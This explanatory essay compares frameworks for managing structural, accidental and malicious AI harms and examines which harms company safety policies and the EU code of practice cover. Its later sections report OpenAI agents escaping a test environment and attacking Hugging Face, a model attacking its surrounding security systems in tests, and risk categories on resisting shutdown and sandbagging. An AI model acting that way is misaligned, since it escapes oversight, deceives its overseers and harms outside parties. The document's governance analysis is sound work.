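# How merging structural, accidental and malicious AI harms in one framework shifts priorities

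## Three kinds of AI harm and what it means to manage them together

Companies, governments and academics write frameworks for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). These set out which harms deserve attention, how much each deserves, and what to do about them. Many frameworks sort harms by cause. Malicious harm, or misuse, occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as when a fraudster clones a voice. Accidental harm occurs when an AI system behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Structural harm comes from the way AI changes incentives, competition or institutions, even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. For example, AI could favour large companies so heavily that one of them monopolises a market and customers suffer.

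A merged framework is a single document or process that applies common rules to at least two of these kinds of harm. Specialists could instead handle each kind under its own rules, much as weapons controls, product safety law and competition law run separately today. Someone who puts a terrorist's pathogen, a faulty autopilot and a slowly forming monopoly on one list has to decide how they compare, and that decision affects which gets money and staff first.

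### The last step before a harm

For years, people usually divided AI harms into misuse and accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these categories leave out a great deal because both "focus only on the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved.

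Policies based on these analyses try to change a single agent, either by deterring a bad user or cutting off their access, or by having a more careful or competent engineer build the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed instead that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their historical example was the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the First World War, even though the trains ran as their builders intended.

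Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to ask how AI changes the situation people act in, and how existing pressures shape the way people build and use AI. They illustrated the second question with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Early commentators blamed the car's vision software, which would make this a plain accident. But by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that a jumpy car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

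The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, came out nine months after the article and complicates its account. The software did fail, tracking Herzberg for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian or predicting her path. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in Volvo's simulations. That system was off for technical reasons rather than vanity. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to rank two sets of commands. The investigators named the human operator as the probable cause, as she had spent about a third of her driving time looking down towards her phone. They listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment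 and supervision, which they traced to an inadequate safety culture, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. The agency's chair called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", as Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported.

So the crash had both accidental and structural causes, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument requires. It fits their stronger claim less well, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so one person's behaviour did matter. Structural causes explain the rate of such crashes better than they explain this one. The investigators called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and another person in the same seat and under the same supervision might well have looked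 away too.

### Cause and shape

Intent, failure and incentives can each cause harms that are sudden or gradual, and that affect a few people or very many. A diffuse harm is spread over many people or a long time, with no single event that marks it. A framework will misplace some of the most important cases if it relies on the common assumption that malicious harms are sudden and dramatic while structural harms are slow and mild.

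Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described how AI could make it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, so that a state might fear losing its forces in a first strike. In a crisis, that fear pushes even a defensive state to escalate early. The result could be a nuclear war in which no AI system fires anything, malfunctions or serves a malicious user. They added that it remained to be seen how plausible this is, but such a war would be a structural harm and about as catastrophic as harms get. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how structural harm can also build up to a catastrophe without any crisis, through incentives to hand AI more and more economic and political functions.

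Malicious harm can also be diffuse. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) noted that most publicly known misuse involved manipulating information, for instance with deepfakes that flatter a political candidate or scam calls that impersonate someone. Each call has a culprit and a victim, but the total harm is spread over many calls with no single date or site of visible damage, and much of it is probably never reported to the police.

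Every combination of cause and shape has plausible members:

| Main cause | Sudden or concentrated | Gradual or diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | A group releases a pathogen it made with AI help | Scam calls and political deepfakes |
| Accidental | An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line and causes a blackout | A loan-screening model turns down minority applicants more often, year after year |
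| Structural | States escalate early because AI has exposed their nuclear forces | Privacy erodes as AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell |

Some researchers now build this separation into their methods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies risks by cause and, separately, by severity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) profiles each risk on seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved, and whether the harm spreads to outsiders. It also treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as two separate risks. Even these more detailed profiles require judgement. Chin codes chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility that a biological attack could start a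 pandemic.

### The quarrel over the categories

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that he considers the large majority of existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction) to be structural, "like climate change". He objected that the older labels, "accident" and "misuse", excuse the people responsible. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the effect, when the developers should have known better and some almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and most people are merely willing to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit. He expected reckless deployment, which neither word describes.

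Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, replied that when a product fails, calling it an accident doesn't excuse the company. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no person or organisation did wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but answered that "accident" still leads people to think developers need only be more careful, and to overlook the incentives pushing them to be less so. Another participant, Steven Byrnes, defended a narrower distinction between an AI doing what its designers intended and an AI doing what they never wanted, but agreed that accident versus misuse is a poor way to divide existential risk. He pointed out that neither word fits if two countries fight a war with advanced AI and it kills everyone in the crossfire.

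*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) has since used the Boeing example on the other side of the argument. It presents the 737 MAX crashes, together with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, as case studies of the organisational dynamics that come before a disaster. Both readings of the crashes can be right, because a company can be to blame for giving in to pressures that most companies in its place would also have given in to. The practical disagreement is whether to direct effort at the company or at the pressures.

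In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone (2022) argued that structure is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, including an accident or a misuse. It therefore makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" should get. One can instead ask how far incentives drive a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. They identified two overlapping groups of cases where the perspective is useful: AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, and risks not usually thought of as AI risks to which AI contributes, such as nuclear war. Clarke put this more simply in a later comment, writing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and that naming a risk after whichever is "mostly" responsible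 leaves "mostly" undefined.

If incentives affect every risk, a merged framework that gives structural harm its own heading may lead its users to consider incentives only under that heading, and to treat the pathogen and the autopilot as purely technical problems. But a framework without that heading has no place for a harm like market concentration.

Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need. They separate misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and from mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. Misalignment and mistakes both count as accidental harm in the three-way split. Structural risks form a fourth area, and Shah and colleagues stress that the areas overlap and are "not a categorization". They then leave structural risks out of scope, arguing that each often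 needs a bespoke approach and that a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. One of the group, Allan Dafoe, had argued for more attention to structural risks in the 2019 article he co-wrote. Their reasoning is sound for a technical research plan, but it would be a worse reason for a government to set structural risks aside.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

"Systemic risk" causes more confusion than any other term in this area, because people use it in two senses that barely resemble each other.

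In the broad sense, "systemic risk" means harm to society at large from the way AI spreads through it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment, uses the term this way and lists systemic risks alongside misuse and malfunctions. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) had already described systemic risks as those that stem from neither accidents nor malicious use, which is the same category as structural harm.

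European Union law ties the term "systemic risk" to the power of the model. The legal definition, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, have a significant effect on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale. Weapons easily fit this definition, and the EU's code of practice names four systemic risks, as Chin notes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. A company could manage all four well and still do nothing about unemployment or concentrated power, which Grey and Segerie also call systemic. EU laws also differ in how they define the term. Financial regulation has precise technical definitions,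 while the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, has only an open-ended list of risks, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out.

### Expected harm and tail risk

Analysts often compare different kinds of harm by calculating expected harm, which is each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. A tail risk is a very unlikely outcome so severe that it may make up most of this sum.

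Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-driving vehicles kill 40 people a year in a country, and that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill a million people there.

- Vehicles: 1 × 40 = 40 expected deaths a year
- Pandemic: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

The pandemic is the larger risk by this measure. Yet after ten years the country would have recorded about 400 road deaths and, with a probability of 99.9 per cent, no pandemic deaths. If the true annual chance of a pandemic is 1 in 100,000, its expected toll falls to 10 deaths a year and road deaths become the larger risk. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that experience can hardly check, since ten years without a pandemic would be almost equally likely in either case.

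Expected harm also leaves out some things people care about. Grey and Segerie report the argument that existential disasters deserve special priority because nobody can learn from them afterwards, but note that people disagree about how to balance them against present harms. "Catastrophic" also has no fixed meaning. Chin's definition requires something like several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order, so it can include structural harms that kill nobody. Grey and Segerie use the word for harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population.

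### Four things merging might do

A merged framework could move priorities in several directions, and more than one of these effects could occur at once.

1. Safeguards might get weaker. Rules that have to fit every harm may favour lowest-common-denominator mitigations, safeguards chosen because they apply to every category though they reduce none of them much. Remedies do differ by cause: Chin matches intended harm with identity checks on customers, and unintended harm with the analysis of past incidents. Against that, Shah and colleagues rely on monitoring and access controls to stop both malicious users and misaligned models, so a shared safeguard need not be a feeble one.

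2. Tail risks might lose out. Common harms come with victims, complaints and statistics. A disaster that has never happened has only arguments and models behind it, and may slip down any list that ranks by evidence.

3. Diffuse harms might lose out instead. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that attacks and system failures hold attention because they are visceral and unambiguous, at the expense of subtler changes. Companies also have less reason to spend on harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The forum essay *What we're missing* compares today's focus on misuse and misalignment to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who expected coal to run out and so never considered what would follow if people went on burning it. Diffuse harms and tail risks could even lose out together, if medium-sized harms that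 are easy to count absorb most of the effort.

4. Coverage might improve because the harms interact. Grey and Segerie hold that most real risks will combine several causes, and that safety measures designed in isolation often fall short for this reason. Competition can rush a release, for example, and a rushed model is easier to misuse and likelier to fail. If they are right, people working within a merged framework should sometimes do what separate teams would not, such as changing an incentive in order to prevent an accident.

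## How company safety policies decide which harms to cover

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on the disasters they intend to prepare for. Most of these policies list a few dangerous abilities and set a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A harm that is not on the list has no threshold, so no test result about it can delay a release under the policy.

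OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first issued in December 2023, sets five criteria that a harm must meet before the framework covers it.

### Five entry criteria

OpenAI reserves the framework for "severe harm", by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with smaller harms through other safety work. To become a Tracked Category, the kind OpenAI watches most closely, an ability has to create a risk that is:

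1. plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm
2. measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model that closely track the potential for that harm
3. severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the bar
4. net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator using the tools of 2021 or so
5. instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists

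An ability has to pass all five tests. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

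Abilities that fail a test but could still contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories. OpenAI promises to study these and work on ways to measure them, but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. The five categories include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to deliberately underperform on safety tests.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list in version 2. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material, remain high. Yet its analysis suggested that nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, and it prioritized nuclear risks in its research. Requiring risks to be measurable can therefore lower the priority of a tail risk, just as it can for a slow harm.

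OpenAI's framework sorts risks by what a model can do, whatever the cause of the harm. A model that can break into a bank could do so for a thief or on its own initiative, so OpenAI plans one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against a misaligned model. The policy therefore combines malicious and accidental harm in one framework. It has no equivalent safeguards for structural harm, which would have to pass the same five tests to be covered.

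### A pathogen, a break-in and a loss of trust

Three examples show how the tests apply to different kinds of harm. OpenAI has not published a decision on public trust, so the last column applies its criteria as written.

| Test | Biological weapon | AI agent breaks into an outside system | Gradual loss of public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes, since it has happened | Arguable, because the path to severe harm is long |
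| Measurable | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Severe | Passes | Passes for attacks on critical systems, though not for a typical break-in | Arguable, because any deaths would be indirect |
| Net new | Passes if the attacker could not have managed it with older tools | Passes if the agent acts with little human help | Arguable, because trust was falling in many places before AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Passes | Fails unless someone can show that trust will not recover |

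A biological weapon easily meets OpenAI's criteria for coverage. OpenAI can describe how a model could help someone with only basic training make a known pathogen. It can test the model on each of five stages, from the initial idea through acquiring and growing the agent to releasing it. The possible toll is far above the severity threshold, and an outbreak would kill people within weeks.

In mid-2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has reported anything close to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the incident on its own would not meet OpenAI's severity threshold. But OpenAI judges each area of capability by its worst plausible scenario. Cybersecurity qualifies because the same skills could cripple military or industrial systems, so OpenAI's cybersecurity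 safeguards also cover lesser attacks.

Damage to public trust is particularly hard to measure. Suppose that, over ten years, cheap fabricated video makes people doubt genuine evidence, until they ignore public health warnings during an epidemic. A laboratory can measure how often viewers mistake one model's videos for real ones, but it can't predict from this how much trust a country will lose. That also depends on how many people post such videos, how platforms spread them, and how honest politicians and journalists are, so the same model could do much more damage in one country than in another.

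The requirement that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" makes slow harms even harder to cover, because they can qualify only as irremediable. While a slow harm is under way, there is nearly always some remedy left to try, such as labelling synthetic video or teaching people to check sources. Somebody would have to prove that none of these would work, probably before anyone had tried them. By the time the evidence was good enough, much of the harm would have happened.

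OpenAI has been more flexible with AI self-improvement, even though faster research does not directly kill anyone. OpenAI warns that new abilities could arrive faster than people can find and control the risks, with consequences it calls hard to predict. This concern is sensible, but the path from there to thousands of deaths is no more precise than the path from distrust to a mishandled epidemic. Self-improvement has a stronger case for coverage than loss of trust because it could happen quickly and a company can observe it in its own offices.

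### How persuasion left the list

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion. Its Critical threshold, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model whose content could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. It argued that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, apparently because they fell short of its definition of severe harm.

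According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI would still address persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of influence operations. It was also helping to steer an industry coalition on tracing the origin of digital content, and supporting state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

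The argument did not convince thezvi, who accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this excused OpenAI from addressing the risk. He argued that society could hardly cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and that such a framework is meant to track dangers well before they arrive. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model, whose answer described the company's reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. The model's answer carries little weight, but the recommendation is reasonable.

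OpenAI's appeal to societal solutions is a weak reason to exclude a risk, because none of its framework's five criteria excludes a risk on the grounds that society has to help with it. The framework commits OpenAI to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness for biological weapons, and to improved policies and defensive tools for cyberattacks. In both cases, OpenAI treats the need for outside help as an extra task and still keeps a threshold for the risk.

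The severity argument for dropping persuasion is stronger. No influence operation has killed thousands of people in a way investigators could trace to a model's persuasive skill, and an experiment in which volunteers change their questionnaire answers is poor evidence about a mass-casualty event. But OpenAI included cyber capabilities because of their worst plausible scenario, and a model that met the old Critical threshold for persuasion could presumably incite large-scale violence. If persuasion was too hard to measure, OpenAI could have made it a Research Category, as it did with nuclear weapons.

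### Where other companies draw the line

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, covers "catastrophic risk" from its models in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026). It uses the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and does not specify a number of deaths. This definition could in principle include structural harm.

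The policy then sets four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers AI that helps people with basic technical training, and the other covers AI that helps well-funded teams make novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third covers misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets, so that it could commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

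The research threshold comes closest to covering structural harm, since a shift in the balance of power could hurt people even if every model worked as intended. But Anthropic is concerned with rapid disruption. A company or state that took 30 years to gain that kind of power would not obviously trigger any threshold.

Both companies do discuss one structural cause, competition, mainly as a limit on their own promises. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm this, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than its competitor. Anthropic went further and rewrote its policy in February 2026. The first version had committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before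 the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The new version separated Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to follow alone. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That may be right. It also means a structural pressure can weaken safeguards against pathogens and sabotage even when the policy treats that pressure as background. Anthropic promises to work for industry-wide rules, but it has no capability threshold for when competition has become too dangerous.

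Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta drew broadly similar boundaries in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta's was the narrowest, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI credits it with informing the five criteria. Microsoft added advanced autonomy, including a model's ability to do AI research. Google DeepMind's September version was the broadest and included harmful manipulation, the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings in ways likely to cause severe harm. So a large developer was able to write a threshold for something close to persuasion five months after OpenAI removed its own. Google DeepMind's wording would still not cover a slow loss of trust that no one intended.

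| Policy | Harms covered | Severity bar | What triggers action | Where other harms go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | Model Spec, usage rules, investigations of misuse |
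| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | The most severe harms, without a number | Crossing a threshold calls for planned safeguards and an analysis of the risk | Usage Policy, research on societal impacts |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Severe harm, without a number | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Google's wider responsibility and safety practices |
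| Microsoft, February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Large-scale threats to national security or public safety, without a number | A high or critical risk rating | General AI governance programme |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Catastrophic outcomes, without a number | High: no release. Critical: stop development | General AI governance programme |

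### What happens to the other harms

Companies have a fair argument for keeping their lists short, since a team with 40 categories to evaluate before each release might evaluate all of them badly. Anthropic wants its safety policy to stay focused on the central measures against the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than grow to cover every obligation the company has. It says other risks matter too and assigns them to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

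The strength of this argument depends on what a company's other policies and research can make it do. A usage policy mainly binds customers. It lets the company close a scammer's account, which helps with diffuse malicious harm, but it has no obvious use when the damage comes from the combined behaviour of millions of people who follow the rules. Researchers who study societal impacts can discover such damage, but Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't require the company to respond to what they find.

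The same goes for persuasion at OpenAI. A Model Spec can shape what a model does in every conversation, so it may be a more powerful tool than a threshold that models seldom reach. OpenAI can also rewrite it, and the company's *Safety* news page lists an updated version on 29 October 2026. Neither the framework nor its announcement specifies how persuasive a model must be before any of the replacement measures would delay its release.

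The safety frameworks are also largely voluntary, and a company can revise them, but they come with more formal oversight. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, name an officer responsible for the policy, give staff a way to report violations anonymously, and commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. Someone who thinks Anthropic has mishandled a biological risk can cite a threshold and a promised response, but someone worried about a gradual loss of trust has much less to cite.

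A company's choice of which harms to cover can also affect other companies, because, as GovAI notes, these frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Laws can also lead a company to cover more harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements, does include harmful manipulation.

### Whether a short list leads to action

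Narrow safety policies may neglect diffuse harms, and their written commitments on tail risks are also weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. The policies commonly lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, clear thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

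These grades apply to the policy documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its policy. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The lack of a search for unknown risks matters most for scope, because companies can't assess a harm for inclusion if nobody has proposed it.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch wrote that the second version had clearer reasoning about how tests and safeguards fit together, and covered misaligned models used inside the company in far more depth. But its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so ailabwatch concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

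#### OpenAI and the Critical cyber threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's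 work as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI reported wider measures. It had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored. The slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

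By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model took over a computer through a well-defended web browser when the browser opened a single file, and how it used two zero-days in another test. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. In a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and other safeguards had to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

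OpenAI also tested whether the same harm could arise accidentally. It gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. A single capability threshold therefore led OpenAI to work against both malicious users and misaligned models, which is a reason to manage those two kinds of harm together.

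It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. But the framework called for a halt, and some Astra training and testing continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that in August it had only failed to rule out the Critical threshold, and that stronger controls were in place by the time it confirmed the result. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that result. The promised update had still not appeared by 28 September, when OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" to set down its new training practices.

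The threshold was also only part of the reason OpenAI acted. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra, and it attributed the two-week training pause to the aftermath of the attack. Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. The break-in was far below the bar for severe harm, but it seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour at least as much as a forecast of catastrophe did.

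Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to finish Astra quickly, but also a reason to delay it if that would reassure the businesses that would buy it.

OpenAI changed who manages these risks at about the same time. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), however, both sides agree that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement, and that all of them report to the head of safety. One framework can therefore cover fairly specialised work. Constantin worried that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

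#### Anthropic and the research threshold

Anthropic's case involves a harm that is much harder to measure. Its threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible main cause and further acceleration is likely.

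Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective over a year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate.

The company has struggled to define the threshold. In its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was getting harder to rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met, and that doing so relied on more subjective judgement than it wanted. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised it again, so that constant or slowing progress would not count even if it would have been much slower without AI.

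METR, an independent evaluator, examined the question with access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders can check this only in part because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

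Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a safety document in which it tentatively judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the safety document covered a single model while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

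Anthropic thus acted on an expectation, before any harm had occurred and before any model clearly had the ability in question. No company in the table has promised to act on a forecast of declining public trust in the same way. If a threshold on AI research can rest on disputed definitions, subjective estimates and secret evidence, poor measurement alone can't justify having no threshold for diffuse harms.

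Meeting the threshold does not automatically commit Anthropic to delaying development. Its plans at this level include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and more thorough attempts to break its own safeguards. Anthropic must also send an outside reviewer any Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold and leaves out important information. It is unclear how this review requirement applies to a finding about future models, because the policy ties it to models that have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has promised to delay development in two situations: if it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own protections fall short of theirs. Otherwise, the policy lets Anthropic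 decide whether to pause or continue.

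## How the EU code ranks harms within one list

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, limits companies' freedom to drop harms from their own safety policies. It requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term the Act ties to a model's capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

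The Act does not specify exactly which risks these are. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign and follow as one way to show that they comply. The experts published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. Over the course of these versions, they changed a single list of risks into a ranked one and put most harms to people's rights in the lower rank.

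### From six risks to four

The first draft listed six risks together: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Companies that signed would have to treat all six as systemic. The entry on manipulation included loss of trust in the media and knowledge becoming more uniform or oversimplified, which can happen without anybody intending it. The experts also described the nature of risks in neutral terms, as sudden or gradual, intentional or unintentional, and rare but severe or common but mild.

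Even this list disappointed the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation. Responding to the first draft, CDT (2024) complained that the experts had favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) introduced the ranking. Companies would "commit to treating" five selected risks as systemic, one of which, "loss of human oversight", now included automated research. They would only "commit to considering" a longer list that included privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material, major accidents and economic stability. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* found it unclear what difference the two verbs would make, and argued that the distinction fit poorly with the place of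 fundamental rights in the Act.

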